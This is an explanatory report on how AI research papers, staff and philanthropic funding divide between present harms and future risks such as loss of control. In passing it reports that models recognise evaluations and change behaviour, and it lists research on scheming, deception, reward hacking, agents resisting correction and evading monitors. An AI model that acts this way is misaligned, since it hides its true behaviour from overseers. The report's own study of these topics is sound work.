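# How research effort is divided between present AI harms and future AI risks

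## What is being divided when people speak of present harms and future risks?

Researchers who want artificial intelligence (AI) to do less damage work on two broad kinds of problem. Present harms are damage that AI systems already in use are causing, such as discrimination, fraud, privacy loss or bad advice. Future risks are damage that has not yet happened and would come mainly from more capable or more widely used systems. The gravest are existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Universities, companies, charities, governments and individual researchers each decide for themselves what to work on. The resulting division of effort can be measured in papers, money or people (usually counted as full-time equivalents, where one unit is the work of one full-time employee). People have argued over that division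 for about a decade, partly because some critics say that attention to future risks distracts from present harms.

An audit of a hiring tool is a good example of work on present harms. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) gave matched fictitious résumés to eight widely used AI platforms that employers use to screen résumés, and found racial and gender bias that varied with the job and the combination of identities. He then tested whether the platforms could do the task at all, using résumés that did not fit the role or had manipulated keywords. Several models that had looked relatively unbiased could not tell relevant experience from irrelevant, so some of the apparent fairness was an inability to tell candidates apart. Auditors also have to decide how much of the hiring process to audit. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an end-to-end audit of a public employment agency, distinguishes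 a tool's behavior from the outcomes of the whole hiring process around it.

A test can also look for a dangerous ability that no released model yet has, namely the ability to escape human control permanently by defeating monitoring and avoiding shutdown whatever its developers do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls for research of this kind, including assessing models for abilities and tendencies that undermine control and defining clear red lines. Testers have no victims to interview and no past case to check their results against. Some models also now recognise when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, saw so many signs of this in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it concluded its tests could not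 give reliable evidence of whether the model behaves as its developers intend.

Suppose one researcher could do either project next year. The audit would probably yield a finding that an employer or a regulator could act on quickly, about people a tool is turning away now. The control test might matter far more, or not at all, depending on whether the ability ever appears, how much damage would follow, and whether a test designed today still works on the model that has it. All anticipatory research, which forecasts a risk or prepares against it before the harm occurs, involves that uncertainty.

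The researcher would also want to know how much work others are already doing on each problem, because the choice depends on marginal value, the good that one more unit of effort would do on top of that work. Effort on a problem tends to have diminishing returns, so researchers may well learn less from the fiftieth audit of a hiring tool than from the fifth. Someone could therefore think hiring bias is the more serious problem and still reasonably choose the control test, or the reverse.

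### The two communities

Many of the people who make such choices belong to one of two research communities. One is AI ethics, which focuses on fairness, accountability, transparency and the social effects of deployed systems. It grew out of work on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory and the social study of science and technology (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, 2024). Its two main venues, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), both date from 2018. An AI ethics researcher might ask whether a facial recognition system works worse for some groups, what recourse a person has against an automated refusal, or what happens to workers when an algorithm manages them.

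AI safety centres on making AI systems, especially advanced ones, reliable, controllable and hard to misuse. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about machines far more intelligent than people as a threat to human survival. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, then set out five technical problems:

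- avoiding harmful side effects
- preventing reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend
- supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check
- letting a system explore safely while it learns
- coping with conditions unlike those in training

Roytburg and Miller also see a heavy influence from effective altruism, a movement for doing the most good with the resources one has.

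Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, trace AI safety to an older origin, the engineering that keeps aircraft, medicines and computer networks safe. Both accounts seem right about part of the field. The people who worry about superintelligence and the people who make image classifiers robust to noise came from different traditions, though both now use the word "safety" in their abstracts.

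*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) notes that AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. Safety papers appear at general machine-learning conferences, as preprints, and on laboratories' websites, and much of the discussion happens on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Safety researchers ask whether a learning system might tamper with its reward signal, whether several AI agents might collude, or whether a language model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer.

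Safety and ethics researchers tend to explain failure differently. Safety researchers often attribute it to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers, according to Roytburg and Miller, attribute it to a social system that passes on old inequities at scale. The two groups still share many topics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both work on uninterpretable models, bad benchmarks, weak governance and, increasingly, malicious use.

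The two communities mostly ignore each other in print. For the 2026 study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score about 3,500 papers on how far each engaged with the other community and combined that community's concerns with its own. They checked 272 of the scores by hand. They classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged, and only 32 papers attacked the other side's outlook outright. Roytburg and Miller, who mapped co-authorship at twelve conferences, report that 83.1% of collaborations stay inside one community. The separation may be less clean than that figure suggests, since 51% of the authors with at least two papers in the same data had published work that matched both the safety and the ethics keywords.

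### The open letters of 2023

Most outsiders learned of the quarrel through a series of public letters. The first was *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and dated 22 March 2023. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. They also asked whether society should risk losing control of its civilisation and whether it should develop nonhuman minds that might eventually replace people. The institute eventually counted 31,810 signatures.

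The first work in the letter's footnotes was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 FAccT paper on large language models. Four of its authors objected to the letter within days. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) wrote that the harms of AI are "real and present" and come from the people and companies that deploy it. They accused the letter's backers of "fearmongering and AI hype" and said the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, including the exploitation of workers, mass data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, one of the four and then at the AI firm Hugging Face, called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have".

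The charge was fair about labour and data, which the letter leaves out, but less fair about synthetic media. The signatories had asked whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda, and had proposed watermarks to help people tell real material from synthetic. Gebru and colleagues endorsed the watermarks proposal in their reply.

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The signatories, who included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement doesn't mention present harms, but the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) includes a line on how crucial it is to address the negative impacts that people around the world already feel.

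A few weeks later, during FAccT's annual conference in Chicago, members of the ethics community issued a statement of their own. VentureBeat counted more than 150 signatories at the time, and the list later passed 250. The signatories wrote that their research "has long anticipated harmful impacts" of AI at every level of capability, and that policymakers should use existing tools.

Some people signed statements on both sides of the divide described in the coverage. Andrew Critch, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Vincent Conitzer and Zachary Kenton all signed both the pause letter and the FAccT statement. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who co-wrote the two literature studies above, signed both the FAccT statement and the statement on extinction. By October the Future of Life Institute had joined the advocacy group Encode Justice in a letter calling for policies against both current and future harms.

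### Why "near-term" and "long-term" are poor labels

Writers often describe the dispute as one between "near-term" and "long-term" concerns. Bristow and colleagues think both terms are inaccurate, because bias and inequality will persist for the foreseeable future, while the difficulty of controlling AI may cause significant harm within a decade. The terms also carry a judgement. "Near-term" can suggest that people with those concerns are short-sighted, and anyone who calls their own work "long-term" is praising it.

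The labels are also out of date. Loss of control used to be the standard example of a distant risk, but Bengio and colleagues now describe behaviour that undermines control as "a major challenge to safety testing in practice".

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, made the most careful case against the distinction. They noticed that people switch between different meanings of "near-term" and "long-term", sometimes within one definition. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, for instance, had defined near-term issues by when they arise and long-term issues by how advanced the AI is. This confusion leads people to misread each other's arguments. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni tried to rebut Bostrom by citing a survey of experts to show that superhuman AI was not coming soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend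 on its coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and how tractable the problem is today.

They proposed replacing the single dimension with four, each of them a spectrum. Capabilities concern how advanced the AI is, from current systems to far more powerful ones. Impacts concern how soon AI affects society, from immediately to the distant future. Certainty concerns how well researchers understand an issue, or how speculative it remains. Extremity concerns scale, and whether a researcher gives priority to effects that might be especially large. Capabilities and impacts are both about time, and are what people usually mean by "near" or "long" term. Certainty and extremity describe motives for choosing a topic, and they tend to conflict, because anyone who wants to work on the largest possible effects usually has to accept more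 speculation.

Separating capabilities from impacts also reveals neglected questions. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices that today's algorithms perpetuate could have irreversible consequences for inequality. Neither label fits this question, because it concerns both current AI and the distant future. They placed most of their own research in this area because they thought others had neglected it.

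Four examples show how a topic can be present on one dimension and future on another.

| | How advanced the AI is | How soon the impact falls | How certain it is | How extreme it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased lending | Current systems | Now, though lost wealth can last for generations | Fairly well understood | Serious for the people refused; rarely catastrophic for a society |
| AI-assisted cyberattack | Current systems, with worse likely from stronger ones | Now | Attacks are on record; a crippling one is a forecast | From one stolen database to failing infrastructure |
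| Gradual concentration of power | Current and future systems | Already under way on some accounts, over decades on others | The trend is arguable, the end point speculative | Possibly extreme and hard to reverse |
| Loss of control | Mostly systems beyond those now released | Unknown, with early signs in tests | In dispute | Up to human extinction |

Biased lending comes closest to a purely present harm, but its effects on a family's wealth may outlast the software by decades. Cyberattacks are both a present harm and a future risk. Anthropic reported that attackers had misused its model for a largely automated set of attacks in 2025, and Bengio and colleagues count cyberattacks among the kinds of misuse that have grown sharply. In the same agenda, they call for defences against attacks that nobody has yet carried out, including attacks on critical infrastructure.

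Concentration of power is hard to classify as either a present harm or a future risk. Gebru and colleagues list it among the ongoing harms, while others study it as a slow threat to democracy that more capable AI would make worse. Both can be right, since it can do damage now and still have its worst effects later. The communities also disagree about how likely loss of control is. Bristow and colleagues report that people in AI safety generally expect uncontrollable systems to become possible if the technology keeps developing, whereas people in AI ethics tend to think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future.

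The terms "present harms" and "future risks" avoid some of this trouble because they depend only on whether the damage is already happening. They are better for classifying individual studies than whole topics. Most lists would put a study of how criminals use chatbots to write fraudulent emails under "cyber misuse", along with a study of whether a coming model could shut down a power grid, but the first deals with a present harm and the second with a future risk. Some projects will still fit both terms.

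### Three divisions that people confuse

Arguments about "how much goes to safety" often mix up three different splits.

The largest division is between work on safety and ethics and work that makes AI more capable. Bengio and colleagues draw this line when they limit their agenda to making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful", and they report that investment in capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts. According to Roytburg and Miller, both the safety and ethics communities complain of this. Some work fits on both sides of the line. Making AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, more reliable protects people from mistakes and also removes one of the main obstacles to selling the agents. A person can believe that capabilities work takes far too large a share without having a view on how to split the rest.

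The split between AI ethics and AI safety is another division, and it separates researchers by where they publish, whom they cite and which methods they trust. This is the division that the 2023 letters showed so vividly.

The division between present harms and future risks concerns the damage that work is meant to reduce, regardless of which research community does it. AI safety includes a great deal of work on present systems. In their 2025 review of 383 mostly peer-reviewed safety papers, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found that the largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as classifiers that fail when data is mislabelled or an image is slightly corrupted. Their method somewhat favoured such papers, because they searched for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", stopped in November 2023, and left out the forums and most of the preprints where writing about advanced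 AI tends to appear. The review therefore cannot establish what share of all safety work concerns the present, but it does show that "AI safety" is not another name for research on future risks. Counting all safety papers or salaries as effort on future risks would overstate that effort.

The newer safety agendas mix present harms and future risks just as much. Bengio and colleagues list sexual abuse imagery and chatbots that reinforce vulnerable users' harmful beliefs as priorities alongside loss of control. AI ethics research also covers existential risk. The pause letter's signatories cited a 2022 paper by Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen on current and near-term AI as a potential contributor to existential risk. The paper appeared at AIES, one of the two main AI ethics conferences.

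## How much published research goes to each?

Papers are the easiest kind of research effort to count, but the main counts group them by topic or research community, not by whether the harm they address has already happened. Estimating the split therefore requires finding how many papers belong to AI safety and how many to AI ethics, then working out how much of the safety research concerns future risks.

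### Safety and ethics papers

The largest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimated that researchers released about 45,000 articles related to AI safety between 2018 and 2023. Output grew by 312% over those years, but safety still made up only about 2% of AI research because the rest of the field was growing quickly too. ETO's earlier *The state of global AI safety research* put the total for 2017 to 2022 at about 30,000.

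ETO's online dashboard, the Research Almanac, now covers 2019 to 2024. For those years, ETO lists 11,829 articles with at least one American author (21% of the total) and 6,772 with at least one Chinese author (12%), which implies a total of roughly 56,000. Part of the rise from 45,000 may come from better data, since ETO also improved its underlying database, according to its *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. All these totals leave out articles published only in Chinese.

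These numbers are large because ETO defines "AI safety" very broadly, as any research focused on making sure that AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real use. That includes aligning AI with human values and monitoring and controlling AI systems, as well as work on biased training data, explanations of automated decisions, and classifiers that make errors on noisy input. When ETO's analysts grouped the articles in their earlier estimate by theme, the notable clusters included algorithmic fairness, gender bias and data poisoning, which is the deliberate corruption of training data. Many of the people who wrote those articles would call themselves AI ethics researchers.

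ETO's definition excludes some research on both present harms and future risks. It leaves out philosophical arguments about what fairness is, most research on privacy-preserving machine learning, and most research on responsible ways of producing training data, all of which matter to AI ethics. It also leaves out research on indirect effects, and ETO gives the example of an article on how widespread AI might eventually destabilise certain types of government, which is a future risk. Policy research is less likely to qualify, whether it deals with present harms or future risks.

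The sorting is also rough. ETO's staff labelled a sample of articles by hand and used it to choose automatic rules, mostly keywords. Each rule had to be right for at least 74% of the articles it flagged. They then trained a classifier on the rules' output. ETO describes the results as estimates, and a difference like that between 2% and 3% is too small to rely on.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) gives a narrower count. It covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine-learning conferences. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes: AI safety, meaning problems with frontier models and misaligned goals; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the safety class.

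Most of those papers are recent. Safety made up 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 and 1.5% in 2023, then jumped to 4.2% in 2024 and reached 8.3% in 2026. The number of safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, and the 2026 figure doesn't yet include NeurIPS.

The team's write-up gives totals only for the safety class, so it doesn't show how safety compares with ethics and fairness at the same conferences. The nearest substitute is a count of "responsible AI" papers, a category that includes fairness, privacy, explainability and security. *The 2025 AI Index Report*, from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counted 992 such papers at leading AI conferences in 2023 and 1,278 in 2024, a rise of 29%. Over the same period, safety papers at the three machine-learning conferences rose from 101 to 370. Responsible AI looks like the larger category and safety the faster-growing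 one, but the categories overlap and each team chose its own list of conferences.

Only Roytburg and Miller have counted both safety and ethics papers with the same method across a large body of research. They classified 6,442 of 102,329 papers (6.3%) from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 as being about safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 (44.6%) were purely about safety, 2,959 (45.9%) purely about ethics, and 609 (9.5%) about both. On this evidence, the two communities publish almost equal amounts.

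The tie depends on two of the twelve conferences, AIES and FAccT, which are the main venues for AI ethics and together supplied 1,349 of the papers. The closest thing to a safety conference on the list, a meeting on secure and trustworthy machine learning, supplied 112. If every AIES and FAccT paper was purely about ethics, then without those two conferences about 56% of the remaining papers would be on safety, 32% on ethics and 12% on both. Ethics researchers may match safety researchers overall largely because they have built places to publish.

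The labels also depend on word lists. Roytburg and Miller drew up 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard papers that matched a keyword but were about something else. A paper counted as pure safety or pure ethics if all its matches came from the corresponding list. The safety list includes "explainability", "testing" and "out-of-distribution", while the ethics list includes "AI governance" and "deepfakes". A paper on explaining loan refusals could therefore count as safety, and one on international governance of extremely powerful AI could count as ethics. Those labels would be reasonable, but they don't show whether a paper is about a present harm or a future risk.

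Roytburg and Miller's data also gives a rough check on the missing ethics figure. They found 2,046 papers on safety or ethics at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, not counting the 2025 editions of ICML and NeurIPS. The 2026 count includes at most 1,320 safety papers from these conferences from 2020 to 2025, even with those two editions included. The other 700 or more are presumably papers on ethics, or on reliability and explanation, which the 2026 count has in a separate class.

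### How much safety research concerns future risks?

AI ethics papers mostly concern present harms. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) assigned risk categories to 1,770 papers from AIES and FAccT and found a heavy skew towards discrimination, exclusion and toxic content. The most common specific topic was bias in automated decisions, followed by the lack of suitable measures of fairness. Malicious use got only brief attention, most of it since 2024. Safety papers are harder to classify by topic.

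The 2025 review *AI Safety for Everyone* was an attempt to answer that from the published record. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched Web of Science and Scopus, two large indexes of mostly peer-reviewed research, and found 2,666 candidate papers. They added 117 by tracing citations from 11 influential works. They then read titles and abstracts, and after that full texts, and dropped papers that gave no clear need for safe AI as a motive or that applied only to one narrow field. That left 383. They labelled each by the type of risk it addressed, and ended up with eight types, listed here from most to least common:

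1. Noise and outliers: systems that fail on mislabelled, unusual or corrupted data
2. Lack of monitoring: systems whose workings people can't inspect, or that breach privacy and ethical rules unnoticed
3. System misspecification: wrong requirements or poor design choices
4. Lack of control enforcement: systems whose goals depart from what people want
5. Unsafe exploration: learning agents that try dangerous actions
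6. Adversarial attacks: deliberate tampering with a system's inputs or training data
7. Non-stationary distributions: conditions that change after training
8. Undesirable behaviour: agents that rewrite their own code, resist correction or take over their own reward signal

The papers that deal directly with existential risk fall in the last and smallest group. Kasirzadeh (2025) wrote in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, a summary for policy readers, that "only a very small fraction" of the papers dealt explicitly with extinction. About two-thirds of the 383 papers proposed or tested a concrete way to reduce some risk.

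This is good evidence that most peer-reviewed safety research before late 2023 had little to do with superintelligence. It doesn't give a percentage for future risks, because the eight types describe how a system fails rather than when. "Lack of control enforcement", for instance, covers both methods for training chatbots to follow instructions and mesa-optimisation, a mostly theoretical worry that a trained system might develop an internal search process with goals of its own.

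The review is also old for a field growing this fast. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh ran their search in November 2023, and more than 90% of the safety papers in the 2026 conference count (2,113 of 2,328) date from 2024 or later.

In their later study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh kept the original 383 papers and added 1,397 from the websites of 35 laboratories and other groups, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as well as from individual researchers. They describe this safety research as mainly "anticipatory", meaning that it tries to reduce risks from AI capabilities before they do damage. Their method made the safety and ethics collections almost the same size, so comparing the sizes can't show which field publishes more.

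Their results only partly support that description. The most common category was misspecification, including poor modelling choices, models that fit their training data too closely, and flawed benchmarks. Papers on lack of monitoring were also common. Frequent topics among them included instrumental goals, which would help an AI system achieve almost any aim (acquiring resources, for example), and systemic risks that build up gradually. Catastrophic uses of AI, such as weapons development, also appeared. Future risks seem to make up a larger share of this collection than of the original 383 papers, probably because so much of the collection came from organisations that exist to study those risks. One of the two researchers did all the labelling, using only titles and abstracts, so small differences between categories are weak evidence.

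### A worked example

The 2026 conference count allows a rough calculation, since its creators also sorted the safety papers into 17 subjects. Nine of these subjects look mainly concerned with future risks:

- dangerous-capability evaluations, which test models for abilities that could enable serious damage (55 papers)
- monitoring, which means watching a model's actions or reasoning for signs of trouble (53)
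- multi-agent safety, on what happens when several AI systems interact (45)
- scheming and deception, in which a model hides its aims from the people in charge of it (34)
- agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how idealised agents would behave (27)
- control, which limits the damage a model could do if it worked against its operators (9)
- strategy and forecasting (8)
- model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study them (5)
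- biological risk (3)

Together they come to 239 papers, or about 10% of the safety papers. Scalable oversight, which means supervising systems whose work people can't easily check, adds 164, bringing the total to 403, or about 17%.

Several of these choices are debatable. A company might monitor a chatbot today to catch fraudsters, and software agents already interact in products people use. Without monitoring and multi-agent safety, the share falls to 6%. Some dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model can help with cyberattacks, which are a present harm as well as a future risk. Scalable oversight is just as hard to classify, because people already struggle to check long pieces of AI-written code.

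Two much larger subjects could shift the figure in the other direction. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, has 657 papers, and alignment training, which teaches models to act as people intend, has 457. Together they make up almost half of all the safety papers. An interpretability researcher could use the same technique to find out why a current model misreads a medical question or to detect hidden goals in a future model. Alignment training stops today's chatbots from insulting users, and some of its developers hope it will also restrain far more capable systems.

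The table shows how much the answer depends on these two subjects.

| What counts as work on future risks | Papers | Share of safety papers | Share of all papers at the three conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nine subjects, without monitoring and multi-agent safety | 141 | 6% | 0.3% |
| The nine subjects | 239 | 10% | 0.4% |
| The nine subjects and scalable oversight | 403 | 17% | 0.7% |
| As above, with half of interpretability and alignment training | 960 | 41% | 1.7% |
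| As above, with all of interpretability and alignment training | 1,517 | 65% | 2.7% |

For papers whose stated subject is a future risk, 10% or 17% is a reasonable figure. The higher figures also include papers that might help with such a risk, whether or not they were written for that purpose. The share could be higher than even 65%, because the remaining papers are mostly about adversarial robustness, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and safeguards. For example, a filter that stops a model from explaining how to make a biological weapon would count as a safeguard, and it is meant to prevent a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

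A finer method would score each paper on its relevance to existential risk. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* explains that such a score was considered but left out because language models judge this relevance poorly and human judgements of it can contradict one another.

The calculation also excludes research that never reached a major conference, so it probably undercounts future-risk research more than other kinds. Control and model organisms, for instance, have only 14 conference papers between them, although safety organisations regularly write about both.

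*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a wider search, which began with about 350 known safety papers and gathered roughly 8,000 papers that cited at least three of them. Anthropic's Claude models then picked out the ones that were clearly about AI safety, leaving close to 4,000. The author was discouraged by the impression that most of these papers weren't substantive and that academics had written them to build careers, not to make a catastrophe less likely. That is one reader's opinion, but it points to a weakness in every count of this kind, because a paper on a future risk adds to the total whether or not it makes anyone safer.

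### What companies publish

Companies that build advanced AI have been moving away from research on some present harms, at least in what they publish. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025. With the help of a language model, they identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sorted them into eight categories. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they credited each institution with a proportional share.

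Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. Within that work, the companies increasingly concentrated on aligning models and on testing and evaluating them, mostly before release, and gave less attention to bias and other problems of products in use. Strauss and colleagues write in the body of their paper that work on ethics and bias in generative AI is far more prominent in academia. Their summary says that only academics now do this work, which fits their data less well.

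They also searched titles and abstracts for words about high-stakes uses of AI and problems with deployed systems, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, false statements by models, and copyright. Only 67 company papers matched, or about 4% of the companies' generative AI research. The companies had 6 papers on behavioural problems such as persuasion and flattery. They had 8 on misinformation, while the universities had 53. No company or university paper in the sample was about addiction to chatbots or emotional relationships with them, although families had already sued over both.

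These percentages probably understate how much attention companies give to present harms. The word lists were short. The medical list, for example, was built around hospitals, clinicians and health insurance, and a paper on diagnosis could easily mention none of them. Bias wasn't a search term. Companies also fix many faults in their products without publishing anything about them. Universities have less reason to avoid embarrassing findings about commercial products, yet they reached only 6% on the same test.

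Work done before release can address present harms as well as future risks. For example, a developer who trains a chatbot before launch not to give dangerous medical advice is preventing a harm that users would otherwise suffer within weeks. Strauss and colleagues used two language models to examine the testing papers more closely, and estimated that 15% to 35% dealt substantively with systems in use. They report that companies now give more thought to existential risks from autonomous models. But their main finding is that companies study the model itself more and its effects on people less, which is only partly a shift from present harms to future risks.

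Company research matters more than the number of papers suggests, because other researchers cite it heavily. After adjustment for shared authorship, the five companies had fewer than half as many generative AI papers as the six universities (1,527 against 3,578) but more citations (about 120,000 against 79,000). When a few large laboratories lose interest in a topic, other researchers may well follow.

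For a simpler count, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety* (2026), a blogger collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, and had a language model judge from the titles whether each was about safety, capabilities or something else. The share about safety rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety of the three.

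This evidence is weak. Anthropic's 86 posts cover about five years, so a few product announcements could noticeably move its line on the chart, and the blogger suggests that the company's product teams may simply have become more vocal. The comparison between companies is weaker still, since DeepMind's index lists research papers while the other two sets are posts chosen for a company website. The blogger also compared safety with capabilities, so the chart would look the same whether a laboratory doubled its safety share by publishing about biased answers or about loss of control.

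### Does most research target present problems?

The common claim that most effort goes to present problems holds for conference papers even under some assumptions that are fairly unfavorable to it. Roytburg and Miller divide the papers into safety and ethics, and here the ethics papers count as work on the present. If 10% of the safety papers concern future risks, future-risk papers make up about 5% of the combined total. If 65% do, the highest estimate in the table, the share is 29%. Counting every mixed paper as future-risk research raises it to 39%. Also leaving out AIES and FAccT, on the assumption that all their papers were about ethics, raises it to 49%.

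These percentages are imprecise because they come from applying the mix of subjects at three conferences to a different set of papers. The error probably favours the claim, because Roytburg and Miller's safety keywords also match a lot of ordinary work on robustness. ETO's far larger collection points the same way, as its notable clusters include fairness and gender bias.

The claim is weaker if "present problems" means present harms. Much of the research that isn't about future risks doesn't study present harms either. For example, a paper on training an image classifier with mislabelled photographs deals with a flaw in existing technology, but often with no particular victim in mind. Most published work in AI safety and ethics studies the kinds of AI system that already exist, but that doesn't mean most of it helps the people those systems are hurting. Research that does help them may also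 be scarce, judging by the 4% and 6% that Strauss and colleagues found for high-stakes uses.

The claim is also doubtful for specialist safety organisations, whose work is a small part of what the conferences accept. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers at the three machine-learning conferences had some link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. People who read mainly the specialist organisations' reports and forum posts will therefore probably see a much greater focus on future risks than people who read the conference proceedings.

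The balance may also be shifting in the proceedings. Adversarial robustness was the largest safety subject at these conferences from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Dangerous-capability evaluations, monitoring and research on scheming still account for only 142 papers between them, but nearly all of those are recent.

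## How many people and how much money go to each?

Counting papers gives a few weeks' work the same weight as a three-year project. Staff numbers and budgets measure effort more closely, but the published figures cover future risks much better than present harms.

### People in AI safety organisations

In 2022 Stephen McAleese estimated that the equivalent of about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety, 300 on technical research and 100 on other work such as policy and advocacy. In *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he put the total at about 1,100, with 600 in technical research and 500 in other work.

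McAleese made the estimate by listing organisations, which he found using Gemini Deep Research, Google's automated web research tool. He then visited their websites and judged how many people at each worked on AI safety. If an organisation also did other work, he guessed what fraction of its staff to count. His technical list has 70 organisations, and those still active in 2025 had 620 full-time equivalents. The other list has 45 organisations with 489 full-time equivalents.

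The largest employer is the UK's AI Security Institute, with 75 full-time equivalents across the two lists. The European AI Office has 50. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have 40 each and OpenAI has 25, all small numbers for companies of their size. About 240 of the technical full-time equivalents are at organisations founded in 2023 or later, so much of this workforce is new. But some of the apparent growth since 2022 probably comes from a longer list. The growth rate that best fits McAleese's technical data is 21% a year, and at that rate 300 people would have become about 530 in three years, not 600.

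The estimate leaves out a lot of people. One academic who works on technical safety commented that McAleese had counted "the number of people working at AI safety organizations", and that many safety researchers in universities and elsewhere don't belong to one. McAleese agreed, giving the example of a language-model researcher who splits the week between new alignment methods and ordinary benchmarks and isn't in his count. The academic also thought McAleese had missed Chinese research institutes and some "responsible AI" programmes at American universities.

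Other errors inflate the count. McAleese credits the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, at Cambridge, with 25 full-time equivalents, but a researcher there said perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to the governance of very advanced AI. Apart Research appears twice in the technical table. The critic expected the omissions to outweigh the overcounting, which seems likely given how many universities now publish on safety.

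The 1,100 figure also includes people who work on present harms. McAleese counted 15 people each at the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which are both better known for studying the social effects of systems already in use. He also told a reader that the largest share of technical staff do experimental work on topics such as alignment, robustness and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards and can already help someone commit fraud.

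Counts of authors are much higher, in the thousands, because one safety paper makes someone an author. If each of the 999 safety papers already counted at the leading machine-learning conferences for 2026 had five authors, there would be almost 5,000 authors, less any repeats. If they each spent a tenth of their working year on safety, they would amount to fewer than 500 full-time equivalents. ETO's much broader definition of safety would add many thousands more authors.

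Nobody seems to have repeated McAleese's count for 2026. At 21% growth, the 620 technical full-time equivalents would have become about 750, but funders have been increasing their budgets much faster.

There doesn't seem to be a comparable head count for AI ethics either, and one would be harder to make. AI ethics researchers are often law professors, sociologists or computer scientists in departments with many other interests. In companies, people who do related work may be on privacy, compliance or fraud teams. The two communities publish about the same number of papers, so they might have similar numbers of researchers, but that is a guess, because auditing a hiring tool and writing a theoretical paper on alignment may take different amounts of work.

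### Philanthropy for future risks

The best current source on charitable money is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest from Manifund, a platform that helps donors find and fund projects. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder in it. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. These were the figures on 1 November 2026.

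| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What the 2026 figure rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Its allocation for catastrophic risks of all kinds |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | An estimate; in June the foundation was finalising over $130m in grants |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | A target in hiring materials that Longview has since taken down |
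| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | An upper limit for all its causes, including animal welfare |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100m | A plan, with over $60m mobilised by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Grants recommended in its main 2026 round |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | The expected size of its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15m | $40m | Private communications |
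| Five smaller funders together | About $17m | About $53m | Mostly estimates and extrapolations |

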